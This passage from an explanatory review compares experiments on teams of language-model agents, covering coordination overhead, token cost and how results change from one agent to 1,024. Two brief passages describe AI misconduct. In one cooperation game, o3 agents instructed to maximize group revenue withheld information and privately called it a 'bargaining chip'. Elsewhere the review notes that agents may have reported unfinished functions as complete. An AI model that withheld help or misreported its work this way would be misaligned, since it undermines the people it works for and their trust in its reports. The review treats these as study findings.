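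Independent teams ranked last on all three measures, which supports the idea that having agents check each other's work helps. The 17.2 figure is weak evidence of how often a user would get a wrong answer. In the regression, the trace measure had no significant effect on its own, but it was associated with lower scores on benchmarks where a single agent did well.

Checking and communicating can also introduce new errors. Kim and colleagues counted coordination failures, such as misread messages, conflicting assignments and agents working from different versions of the facts. The rate was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for who talks to whom.

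### Assigned work and self-organized work

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* varied the number of agents separately from the way they divided the work, which makes the two effects easier to tell apart. Teams of one to five agents wrote small programs: a library of mathematical functions, a tool for analysing sales data and a tool for drawing graphics. Each program consisted of 20 functions, each with its own file and tests. All agents in a team were copies of one model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

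The researchers also varied how much the functions depended on one another. In the highly parallel version, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. The mixed version had ten independent functions and a chain of ten in which each depended on the one before. In the highly serial version, the chain had 16 functions. They ran every combination five times with the functions assigned in advance and five times with agents choosing their own.

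Across all tasks and team sizes, the median team with assigned work finished 1.36 times as fast as one agent. The median self-organizing team had a speedup of 0.88, so it took about 14% longer than one agent. Assigned teams were faster with all three models.

The self-organizing teams lost time to conflicts and conversation. They had a median of 19 failed tests, against 4 for assigned teams. These were failures during the work, not faults in the finished programs, but each one took effort to repair. The self-organizing teams also had more idle rounds and sent more messages, and the number of messages rose with team size. In one run, three agents claimed the same number-formatting function in the first round. Two of them planned to round to two decimal places or left the number of places open, while the third planned to round to three.

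The one advantage of self-organizing teams was that they waited less for slow agents. In assigned teams, the delay was greatest when functions depended on one another, because agents later in a chain have to wait for those before them. The slowest agent finished a median of 3.9 seconds after the average in the mixed version and 1.7 seconds after it in the parallel version.

The paper calls these teams centralized, but they had no orchestrator agent. A program assigned the functions, using dependencies the researchers had specified. An orchestrator would have needed tokens and time to plan, and could have misjudged a dependency, so a team with one would probably gain less than the 1.36.

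The handling of unfinished runs, by contrast, probably makes the gap between the two ways of working (1.36 against 0.88) look smaller than it is. When a team ran out of rounds, the researchers repeated the run up to two more times and excluded it if it still failed. Only self-organizing teams needed this, 91 times in total and 60 of them with GPT-5.2, so the analysis leaves out the slowest self-organizing runs.

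Finally, agents reported when a function was complete, and the system did not check whether it passed its tests. Some of the measured speed could come from agents reporting unfinished work as complete. This seems unlikely to explain the assigned teams' lead, because failed tests were less common in those teams.

### What the speed cost in tokens

The researchers compared the assigned teams' speedups with the limits set by Amdahl's law. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 in the highly parallel version, 1.7 in the mixed one and 1.2 in the highly serial one. The teams' speedups followed the same order. In the highly parallel version, the teams reached a speedup of 2.19, compared with an average limit of about 2.7 for two to five agents. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash caused most of the shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below the limit.

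The teams fell further short of what the tasks allowed than the published comparison suggests, because Amdahl's law assumes that all other agents stop during the sequential part. In these tasks, one agent could work through the chain while others wrote the independent functions. If all functions took equally long, two agents could finish the mixed version in half the time, a speedup of 2, with one writing the ten chained functions and the other the ten independent ones. Amdahl's law gives only 1.33. For five agents on the highly parallel version, the possible speedup is 5, compared with 3.6 under Amdahl's law.

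*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* compared token use with speed by dividing each team's tokens by the single agent's and subtracting the team's speedup. A team that used three times the tokens to work twice as fast would score 1. The median for assigned teams was 0.02, so their token use and speed rose by about the same factor. The median for self-organizing teams was 1.17, because their token use increased with team size but their speed did not.

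Assigned teams also wasted tokens when the work could not be divided. On the highly serial tasks, they used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent, for a speedup of 1.13 times. The program had given the whole chain to one agent, but the system still called all the others in every round and sent them the updated task list. They replied that they had nothing to do, offered help or congratulated the agent that was working. In one run on a mixed task with Gemini 3 Flash, such messages made up 45% of all replies. Self-organizing teams had a similar problem. In one, a Claude agent sent the same message in 13 consecutive rounds to say that it was blocked.

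Software could avoid much of this overhead by calling an agent only when it has something to do. The figure of 5.83 is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum overhead for serial work, but it does show how high the overhead can get when a team isn't designed to handle idle agents.

### Tokens per agent

The experiment by Wu and colleagues covers the widest range of team sizes of the three. Teams of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents built eight web applications, including an online shop, a library system and a birthday reminder. All teams used the same model (a version of Kimi K2), task descriptions and instructions for each role.

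Total token use rose with every increase in team size, but Wu and colleagues focus on tokens per agent. This figure fell at first and then rose, with its minimum at six agents for a cinema booking system and close to eight for the other seven applications. The researchers call the team size at the minimum optimal and the region around it "coordination-efficient".

Tokens per agent is a weak measure of efficiency because agents are an input, not an output. A user pays for all the tokens and wants a working application, and dividing by the number of agents can make a more expensive team look more efficient. Suppose a job needs 64,000 tokens however many agents work on it, plus 5,000 for each agent's instructions and 1,000*n*² for contact between *n* agents. Going from two agents to eight would raise the total from 78,000 tokens to 168,000 but lower the tokens per agent from 39,000 to 21,000.

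| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 | 168,000 | 21,000 |
| 16 | 400,000 | 25,000 |

Tokens per agent are lowest with eight agents, as in the experiment. But if all four teams build the same application, the team of eight uses 2.4 times as many tokens as the single agent. Much of the early fall in tokens per agent comes from dividing the fixed 64,000 tokens among more agents, which doesn't reduce the total.

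A larger team could still be worth the tokens it uses if it built a better application or finished sooner. The scaling test recorded only tokens, so it doesn't show whether larger teams did either. Total tokens per correctly completed application, together with the time taken, would have been a more useful measure.

Tokens per agent fell between four and eight agents in most of the applications, so the total less than doubled, while between 16 and 32 agents they rose and the total more than doubled. This suggests that contact between agents uses a larger share of the tokens in larger teams, but it does not prove it, because Wu and colleagues could not separate tokens used for coordination from tokens used for the work itself.

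### Fewer links and more tokens

Wu and colleagues designed the Surgical Team Model to limit coordination overhead. The name comes from Brooks's proposal to organize programmers like a surgical team, in which specialists support one person in charge. A coordinator splits the task, gives the parts to agents with roles such as architecture, coding or testing, passes results between them and assembles the application. Specialists contact each other directly only where one part depends on another, so the number of links grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents rather than to its square.

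The Surgical Team Model, which is led by a coordinator, used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT on five web applications, averaging 7,637 compared with 1,896. It also took 136 seconds instead of 24. However, 84% of the required functions worked, compared with 51% for MetaGPT. Wu and colleagues define efficiency as quality divided by cost but do not calculate it for their results. By that definition, MetaGPT was more than twice as efficient. This result partly reflects the definition, which gives credit for partial functionality even though a half-working online shop may be of no use to its owner.

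The token counts are doubtful. They are supposed to include everything the model reads and writes, but MetaGPT averaged only 1,896 tokens per application over 15 calls. That is 126 tokens per call, or fewer than 100 words, for the role's instructions, the other agents' work and the reply. The counts probably leave out some or all of the text that the agents read, which is what a topology with fewer links is meant to reduce.

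Wu and colleagues also compared their team of agents with Claude Code, a coding agent that they used as a single-agent baseline. The team completed 85.7% of the required functions with an average of 7,437 tokens, and Claude Code completed 82.0% with an average of 7,280. One row of these results can't be right. For an inventory system, it lists 1,070 lines of working code from Claude Code and 861 from the team, but the same total of 1,174 tokens for both. That is little more than one token per line, while the other four applications took between 11 and 16. The identical totals also suggest a copying error.

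Leaving out that row raises the average token counts to about 9,000 for the team and 8,800 for Claude Code. The difference is still only 2%, so the error hardly affects the comparison. The same row accounts for most of the difference in speed, because the team took 34% longer than Claude Code with the row included and 6% longer without it. On these five applications, a coordinated team did about as well as a single coding agent for about the same number of tokens.

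None of this tests the main argument for the Surgical Team Model, that it should cope better than other designs as a team grows. Wu and colleagues did not run it at a series of team sizes. The scaling test used a different workflow and a different model, so its results don't show how the Surgical Team Model would scale.

### Where the three experiments agree

Larger teams generally used more turns or tokens in total, and in the two experiments that measured results, the gains were small or absent. In the first, decentralized teams took 3.6 times as many turns as one agent and solved about one more task in a hundred. In the second, self-organizing teams used more tokens as they grew but got no faster. In the third, total token use kept rising up to 32 agents, but the experiment did not measure what the extra tokens achieved.

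The first two experiments also show that a team's organization can matter as much as the number of agents. Kim and colleagues measured 28 turns for one kind of four-agent team and 44 for another. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, teams of the same models working on the same programs were usually faster than one agent when they were assigned work and slower when they had to divide it themselves. An overhead figure for a four-agent team therefore means little without a description of how its agents work together.

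The experiments disagree on how fast overhead grows. According to the formula from Kim and colleagues, turns per agent rise from 5.5 for a single agent to 9.1 in a team of four. Wu and colleagues found that tokens per agent fall until a team has about eight members. Sander and colleagues found that resource use grew roughly in proportion to team size, in teams of up to seven working on command-line tasks. The studies used different tasks, models and units, and a team can take more turns while writing less in each. Running a particular team at several sizes, alongside a single agent, gives a better estimate of its overhead than any of the published curves.

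## What happens when a team grows to dozens, hundreds or a thousand agents?

Experiments with large teams have given very different results. One team was still improving at 1,024 agents, while other teams failed nearly every task at 50 or 100. Large teams have done best when agents could finish separate pieces of work and each piece counted, and worst when every agent had to reach a correct answer that depended on the other agents.

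### A thousand agents on a fixed graph

Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Their system, MacNet, arranges agents in a directed acyclic graph, in which work moves only forward. Each node has an actor, which writes or revises the work, and each link has a critic, which tells the next actor what to improve. An actor starts once all the actors before it have finished, and if it receives several versions, it merges them.

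The reported "over a thousand agents" includes critics as well as actors. The largest networks had 64 actors, with one critic for each link between them. A full mesh of that size has 2,016 links and therefore 2,016 critics, or 2,080 agents in all, while a chain has only 63 critics. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 for every agent.

MacNet limits how much agents have to read by passing on only the finished version of each actor's work, not the discussion behind it. Qian and colleagues calculated how much text the last agent in a mesh has to handle. The amount grows with the square of the number of actors when full discussions are passed on, but only in proportion to that number when just the finished versions are. For 64 actors and three exchanges per link, their formulas give a 19-fold reduction. The team's total work still grows quadratically.

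The tests covered exam questions (a benchmark called MMLU), short programs (HumanEval), whole software projects and creative writing. Qian and colleagues compared topologies using networks of only about four actors. Irregular networks, made by randomly deleting links from a mesh, had the best average score, 0.652 out of 1. The mesh scored 0.632, the star 0.627 and the chain 0.608, while a single agent reasoning step by step scored 0.576. The irregular networks also took about half as long as the mesh. Qian and colleagues suggest that a dense mesh overloads agents with information, while a few random links act as shortcuts between distant agents.

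The irregular networks' lead over the single agent comes entirely from the exam questions, where they scored 0.688 and the single agent scored 0.354. On the other three benchmarks, the irregular networks averaged 0.640 and the single agent 0.650, while the star and the tree both averaged about 0.69. The single agent also wrote better short programs than any of the six topologies. Some of the exam scores are also suspiciously low. GPTSwarm, a comparison system, scored 0.237 on four-option questions, where guessing would give 0.25. These results are weak evidence that irregular networks are better in general.

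### Is there a scaling law for agents?

Qian and colleagues then doubled the number of actors repeatedly, from 1 to 64. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. They fitted a logistic curve to the results:

quality = *γ* / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *v* − *α*))) + *δ*

Here *v* is the number of actors, *δ* is the starting level, *γ* is the total rise, *α* sets where the rise is steepest and *β* sets how steep it is. In most topologies, performance levelled off at around a hundred agents, counting both actors and critics, and Qian and colleagues suggest about 16 actors as a reasonable size. The thousand-agent networks ran successfully, but most of their agents added little.

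The curve describes the results, but it has four adjustable parameters and was fitted to only seven team sizes, so the fit is weak evidence for the law. The parameters also differ between topologies, so a curve fitted to one topology doesn't predict how a team with another will grow.

Qian and colleagues suggest that larger networks do better because more critics notice more kinds of flaw. If each critic has a 1% chance of spotting a particular bug, the 6 critics in a mesh of four actors have a 6% chance of catching it between them, and the 120 critics in a mesh of sixteen have a 70% chance. These figures assume that the critics err independently, which copies of one model often don't.

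Longer output may explain part of the gain. Work from 16 actors was about 7.5 times as long as work from one, and Qian and colleagues note that some of their metrics favour longer work. Extra computing alone probably does not explain the gain. When they gave the single-agent methods as many model calls and took a majority vote, performance rose by only 0.9% and levelled off at about eight agents.

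Later work treats the law as one finding among several. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls the evidence on scale "mixed" because other studies have found that more model calls can make results worse and that debate doesn't always beat a well-tuned single model.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* tested nearly the opposite of MacNet's design. Up to eight agents spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the answer. The agents used small and large versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Teams of the small models got worse as they grew, while teams of the large ones usually improved at first and then declined. The decline was steepest in logical subjects, where the larger Llama model's accuracy fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. Token use grew with the square of the team size.

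The study presents this rise and fall as a general pattern, but its definition covers only teams that match or beat a single agent at two or more sizes, so teams that only get worse don't count as counterexamples. The larger Llama model was an exception in philosophy, where its accuracy fell and then partly recovered with eight agents. By then, so many agents were repeating the usual answer that they outweighed the earlier mistakes. The researchers used only 17 questions per subject and ran them three times.

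The two studies are compatible, because MacNet's agents never read one another's discussions. Larger sequential teams lost accuracy even at a fixed context length, so MacNet's filtering may help by removing distracting or contradictory reasoning as well as by saving space.

### Splitting information among a hundred agents

In both of those studies, every agent could see the whole question. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, gave each agent only an equal share of the data, so that no agent could find the answer alone. The benchmark has 30 tasks of three kinds:

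- In aggregation tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can process its own share and send one result to a collector.
- In neighbour tasks, such as computing a running total, each agent mainly needs results from the agents next to it.
- In global tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

Liu, Yang and colleagues tested three open-weight models in teams of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 agents, which communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. The prompts explained the structure of the task, but nobody assigned roles or appointed a coordinator. The average share of agents that submitted the correct answer was 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. The table gives this success rate for DeepSeek-V3.1.

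| Task | 2 agents | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | 85.0% | 72.0% | 68.7% | 65.7% | 38.1% | 40.6% |
| Neighbour | 61.7% | 55.3% | 28.3% | 29.5% | 17.4% | 14.3% |
| Global | 36.2% | 17.2% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No way of communicating was best for every model. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts and the other two with direct messages.

Each agent's share of the data stayed the same size, so a team of 100 had 50 times as much data to process as a team of two. To see how much harder this made the tasks, Liu, Yang and colleagues gave all the data to a single GPT-OSS-120B agent. Its success rate on aggregation tasks fell from 96.7% with two agents' data to 20.0% with that of 100 agents. Some of the decline in the table therefore comes from the tasks getting larger, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when more agents share a fixed amount of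 data.

The single agent still beat teams of every size on every kind of task. The size of its lead is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of team scores for this model. Two-agent teams, for example, average 61.7% in the comparison with the single agent and 34.4% in the main results, both below the single agent's 88.9%.

The test is also stricter than most real work, because every agent has to submit the full answer. In the annual-report task, only the orchestrator would need to know which company grew fastest.

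### Missing information and bad combination

Liu, Yang and colleagues use the term "Communication-Reasoning Gap" for their conclusion that agents exchange information well but fail to combine it. The agents often found a suitable pattern of communication. In one team of 20 looking for the largest number, nearly all messages went to one agent, which became the collector without being told to. In a sorting task, nearly every agent messaged nearly every other, as the task required.

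Their classification of failures is more mixed. The most common failure was in collecting information. In 37.2% of the runs they examined, at least some agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough of it. In one case, an agent in a team of 100 had contacted only 28 others when it submitted 208 instead of the correct answer, 114. In 29.9% of the runs, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6%, agents had received all the data but calculated incorrectly. A run could have more than one of these problems.

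Liu, Yang and colleagues also report that on aggregation tasks, 88.0% of DeepSeek agents came close to the right answer but only 62.0% got it exactly. They take this to mean that the agents had almost all the information and failed to combine it. But an agent that is missing two of 100 numbers and adds up the rest correctly will also come close.

Agents in large teams did not send enough messages to contact everyone. The reported message densities work out to about 14 messages per DeepSeek agent in teams of both 20 and 100, averaged over the three ways of communicating. That is enough for an aggregation task if the messages go to one collector, but far too few for each agent to gather the data itself. Using a collector doesn't solve the global tasks, because the collector has to process everyone's data. Teams in which a leader emerged did worse on those tasks.

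### Why free help still runs short

In Silo-Bench, combining the data can be hard even after an agent has collected it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) made that step trivial. Ten agents each had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four specific pieces of information out of 100 spread across the team. A public directory listed who held each piece. Agents could send any number of messages and kept a copy of whatever they shared. All agents were instructed to maximize the group's revenue.

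A simple script that requested every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. None of the eight language models matched it. Yadav and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20 agents.

| Model | Tasks completed, 10 agents | Tasks completed, 20 agents | Per agent, 10 | Per agent, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 16.1 | 14.6 |
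| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 8.4 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Script | 204.0 | 400.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

Total output rose for seven of the eight models, but output per agent fell for six. The script's output per agent hardly changed, so the larger game was not inherently much harder.

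Yadav and colleagues report much steeper declines in "pipeline efficiency" between ten and twenty agents, from 95.1% to 30.3% for GPT-5-mini and from 44.6% to 18.4% for o3. These figures appear to mix two measures. The ten-agent figures are the share of ready tasks that agents submitted, while the twenty-agent figures equal the tasks completed divided by 400. On the twenty-agent scale, GPT-5-mini falls from 37.6% to 30.3% and o3 rises slightly, from 17.2% to 18.4%.

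Helping doesn't reduce the sender's revenue, but the sender still has to notice the request, find the right piece and decide to send it. Small lapses add up because a task needs four pieces. If each request has a 90% chance of a prompt answer, all four arrive promptly 66% of the time. At 80%, this falls to 41%. In a larger team, each agent also has more colleagues, messages and directory entries to keep track of. Yadav and colleagues attribute the lower output per agent to this more complex planning.

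Some agents also chose not to help. o3 reached 95% of the script's output when software answered every request automatically, but only 15% when software made the requests and o3 had to answer them. In 39% of the private notes they wrote before acting, o3 agents mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. One called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining.

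The number of incoming requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, so unwillingness may be only part of the explanation. Automatic requests cut its output from 50% of the script's to 17%, even though it had answered most requests in the ordinary game. The same could happen in a larger team, but Yadav and colleagues separated requesting from answering only in teams of ten, so the cause of the further loss in teams of 20 is uncertain.

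In the teams of ten, telling agents exactly when to request, send and submit doubled GPT-5-mini's output, and a small bonus for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's.

### When everyone's choices have to fit together

*AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could organize themselves when each could message only its neighbours in a network. The five tasks included electing a single leader, agreeing on a value, and dividing into groups with no two neighbours in the same group. In networks of 4 to 16 agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 80% of the problems and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48%. The paper tested larger networks only with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose success rate fell steadily to near zero at 100 agents.

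The scoring explains some of this decline, because a network succeeds only if all its agents give compatible answers. If each agent independently had a 95% chance of answering correctly, a network of 16 would succeed 44% of the time and a network of 100 only 0.6% of the time. Scores can therefore be near zero even when most agents answer correctly.

The transcripts also show coordination failures. Some agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out. Others followed a strategy without telling their neighbours, or accepted false information about the network. Grötschla and colleagues also found agents helping neighbours resolve conflicts, so messages could correct errors as well as spread them.

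Sometimes one shared fact is enough to prevent a failure. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a test in which agents harvest from a common stock that regrows. Agents using two existing methods calculated that a single harvester could safely take half the stock, and each asked for that much regardless of how many others were harvesting. With 100 agents, more than a fifth took too much under each of four existing methods. When every agent read the number of harvesters from the same description and divided the safe harvest by it, almost none took too much.

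### From one agent to 1,024 on the same program

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger teams with a newer model, GPT-5.6-sol. The agents had six hours to rebuild existing software from scratch without internet access. The five programs included FFmpeg, which processes video, and pandoc, which converts documents. The score was the share of automated tests the rebuilt program passed.

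Agensh has no orchestrator, and all workers receive the same prompt apart from their ID. Each worker reads what others have done, claims a part of the work, builds and checks it, merges it into the shared program and starts again. Git, a system for tracking changes to code, keeps earlier versions and detects conflicting edits. Workers also post findings, failed attempts and claims to a searchable record, and can message each other directly to resolve overlapping work.

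Across the five programs, the average score rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. Zhan and colleagues tested 1,024 agents only on pandoc, where the score rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. Each doubling of the pandoc team added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that.

Larger teams also reached a given score sooner. On pandoc, a team of 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the half-hour check and a team of 8 by the 90-minute check, while a single agent took more than two hours.

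The teams had equal time, so larger teams could use more computing. Over six hours, 1,024 agents can work for 6,144 agent-hours, while a single agent works for six. The experiment therefore shows what more agents can add before a deadline, but not whether they are a good use of a fixed budget. Communication may also have used many tokens, because the software forwards every entry in the shared record to all the other workers. If each of 1,024 workers posted one 50-token entry, the team would read about 52 million tokens.

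Zhan and colleagues describe new forms of cooperation in larger teams. In a team of 8, workers agreed on how their components would connect. In a team of 32, one worker found an error in a contribution that several others had approved, and they withdrew their approval until its author fixed the error. In a team of 128, workers chose reviewers with relevant experience and reused a procedure for merging code. In a team of 1,024, several workers specialized in merging, so if one was unavailable, others could turn to another specialist. These are examples from the records, and Zhan and colleagues did not test how much each form of cooperation contributed to the score.

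### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Agents | Models | Who organized the work | What counted as success | Effect of a larger team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | 1 to 64 actors, plus critics | GPT-3.5 | Researchers, with a fixed graph | Quality of one finished product | Rose, then levelled off |
| *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* | 1 to 8 | Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 | Researchers, with a fixed speaking order | One correct answer | Usually rose, then fell, with the large models |
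| Liu, Yang and colleagues | 2 to 100 | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next | Agents | Every agent finds the answer from split data | Fell |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | Eight, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents | Each completed task counts | Total usually rose, output per agent usually fell |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 20 to 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agents, through neighbours | All agents' answers fit together | Fell to near zero |
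| Zhan and colleagues | 1 to 1,024 | GPT-5.6-sol | Agents, with a shared workspace | Each passed test counts | Rose, with smaller gains |

Designing the topology in advance doesn't explain the difference by itself. The sequential teams had a fixed order and often got worse, while the Agensh workers organized themselves and improved. The Agensh workers did have a designed environment, with software that recorded claims, kept old versions and detected conflicting edits. Agents in Silo-Bench and AgentsNet had to track these things through their own messages or files.

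The need to pool information explains more. A worker rebuilding pandoc can add support for one document format without knowing how every other part works, and the tests for that format count towards the score. In a sorting task, the whole answer is wrong if any agent's share of the data is missing. Yadav and colleagues' game lies between the two, because each task needs information from only a few agents and is scored separately. Its total output usually grew with team size.

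These comparisons can't establish the cause, because the experiments also differ in their models. Nobody has run GPT-5.6-sol on all of these tasks, and stronger models have appeared since all six experiments, including Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has tested that model in teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, and according to *Avalon-M1* (2026), scores rose with diminishing returns, as they did in Agensh.

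Teams of stronger models may be able to grow larger before they break down, but a model's general ability doesn't reliably predict how well it works in a team. Across the eight models Yadav and colleagues studied, ability had almost no correlation with output, and o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) leaves open whether larger models will learn to coordinate from human text alone or will need training for it.

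## When is it better to add agents, and when to strengthen each one?

At the same cost, strengthening one agent is usually better when each step depends on the one before, and adding agents is usually better when the work splits into separate parts. A fair comparison holds cost equal because a single agent can also use extra tokens. If one run of a model costs $1, a user with $10 could run ten copies, let one copy reason for ten times as long, or switch to a model that costs ten times as much.

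### Voting without interaction

*More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) made the early case for adding agents, reporting that performance rises with their number. Its method, Agent Forest, puts the same question to a model many times and takes a vote. The agents never see each other's answers. Software picks the answer with the highest total similarity to the others. This means comparing every pair of answers, but the comparisons need no further model calls, so token use grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

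Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote among three voters is right 65% of the time, among five 68% and among twenty-five 85%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy, to 15% with twenty-five voters. On open-ended questions, the right answer can win with fewer than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. But voting favours the answer the model gives most often, so it can't help when that answer is wrong.

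*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) retested Agent Forest with 1 to 25 agents. Adding agents improved math results but did not close the gap between ordinary and deliberately altered questions. The researchers formed teams by grouping the 25 answers they generated for each question. This gave twelve teams of two but only one each of 15, 20 and 25, so the results for large teams are less certain.

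Voting also wastes calls on easy questions. *EMS* (2026) asks the voters one at a time, starting with those it ranks highest, and stops once the majority is settled. If the first five of nine voters agree, the team saves four calls, but it takes longer because the voters no longer answer at the same time.

### Why identical agents stop adding evidence

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If any two voters' errors have correlation *ρ*, then *n* voters are worth about

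*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5, four voters are worth 1.6 independent voters and sixteen are worth 1.9. No number of them is worth more than 2.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, describe the same limit in terms of information. An agent helps only if it supplies evidence the others have not. They call each independent source of evidence an effective channel. In their model, each channel has a chance *α* of supplying any missing piece of evidence, so *K* channels leave at most (1 − *α*)^*K* of the original uncertainty about the answer. With *α* = 0.3, two channels leave up to 49% and four leave up to 24%. Four agents that reason differently can therefore be more useful than sixteen copies of one agent that together provide only two channels.

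They tested this with teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks of short questions on subjects including arithmetic, logic and medicine. The agents used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). In some teams, each agent had a persona, such as a mathematician or a careful logician. The table shows the results for voting.

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
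|---|---|---|
| One model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% |
| One model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that teams of identical agents level off at about four agents and diverse teams at about eight. Their headline result is that two diverse agents match sixteen identical ones, but they averaged the results for one-model teams over the three models. A mixed team may therefore win partly because it includes the best of the three, and the evidence does not show that mixing models beats sixteen copies of the best one.

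Voting adds little with only two agents, because there is no majority when they disagree. If the software breaks ties at random, the pair is exactly as accurate as its members are on average. The pair's lead over sixteen copies must therefore come from the choice of models, their instructions or the tie-breaking rule. The larger mixed teams are better evidence that diversity helps, because they can reach a majority even when some members disagree.

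Yang and colleagues estimated the number of channels without knowing the right answers by measuring how similar the agents' outputs were in meaning. Their measure, *K*\*, is 1 if all outputs are alike and equals the number of agents if the outputs are unrelated. On a set of science questions, giving the agents different personas raised *K*\* from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Using different models raised *K*\* only to 1.25 but accuracy by 2.5 points. Agents with different personas may explain themselves differently and still make the same mistakes.

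*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a pilot test to measure separately how distinct the agents' answers are and the extent to which the agents are right and wrong on the same questions. An exponent *β* describes what happens as the team grows. If *β* is near zero, the team has reached a hard ceiling, and if it is above zero, new agents still add independent evidence.

### One agent and a team with equal thinking budgets

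Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported advantages of teams come from extra computation. In their theoretical argument, *C* is everything a single agent can read, and *M* is the messages a team writes from *C*. An agent that has *C* could write the same messages itself and answer from them, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than that of an agent that sees only *M*.

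This holds only if the single agent uses *C* perfectly, which real models do not. It also does not apply when agents find new information with tools, because their messages then contain information that was not in *C*.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, such as a person's birthplace and then that town's founder. They limited thinking tokens, which a model writes as it reasons before answering, and gave a single agent the same total as each team. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps for successive workers. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge chose among them. The table shows average accuracy.

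| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning in any arrangement. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led clearly, but at 10,000 debate and the ensemble had almost caught up. The single agent gained less than one point from a tenfold increase in its limit, so this kind of vertical scaling levels off too.

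Tran and Kiela report that at limits above 100 tokens, the single agent was always the best system or tied with it. Their test for a tie is lenient, since it requires only that the two systems' 95% confidence intervals overlap. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, for example, they counted a tie at a limit of 5,000 tokens, where debate reached 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%.

On the other hand, the budgets understate how many tokens the teams used. They count thinking tokens but not prompts, so they leave out the tokens agents used to read each other's messages. The budgets were also only upper limits, and single agents used fewer tokens than the teams did. If both had used the same total number of tokens, the single agent's lead would probably have been larger.

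Tran and Kiela then damaged the text of the questions to see when a team would do better. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences reduced the single agent's lead without reversing it. Teams may therefore help more with misleading material than with material that is merely long. These tests used one model and a limit of 1,000 tokens.

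### Gains and losses by task

Agents could answer those questions from text alone. Kim and colleagues instead tested agents that used tools, and found that the effect of a team depended heavily on the task. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Task | Solved by one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
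| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
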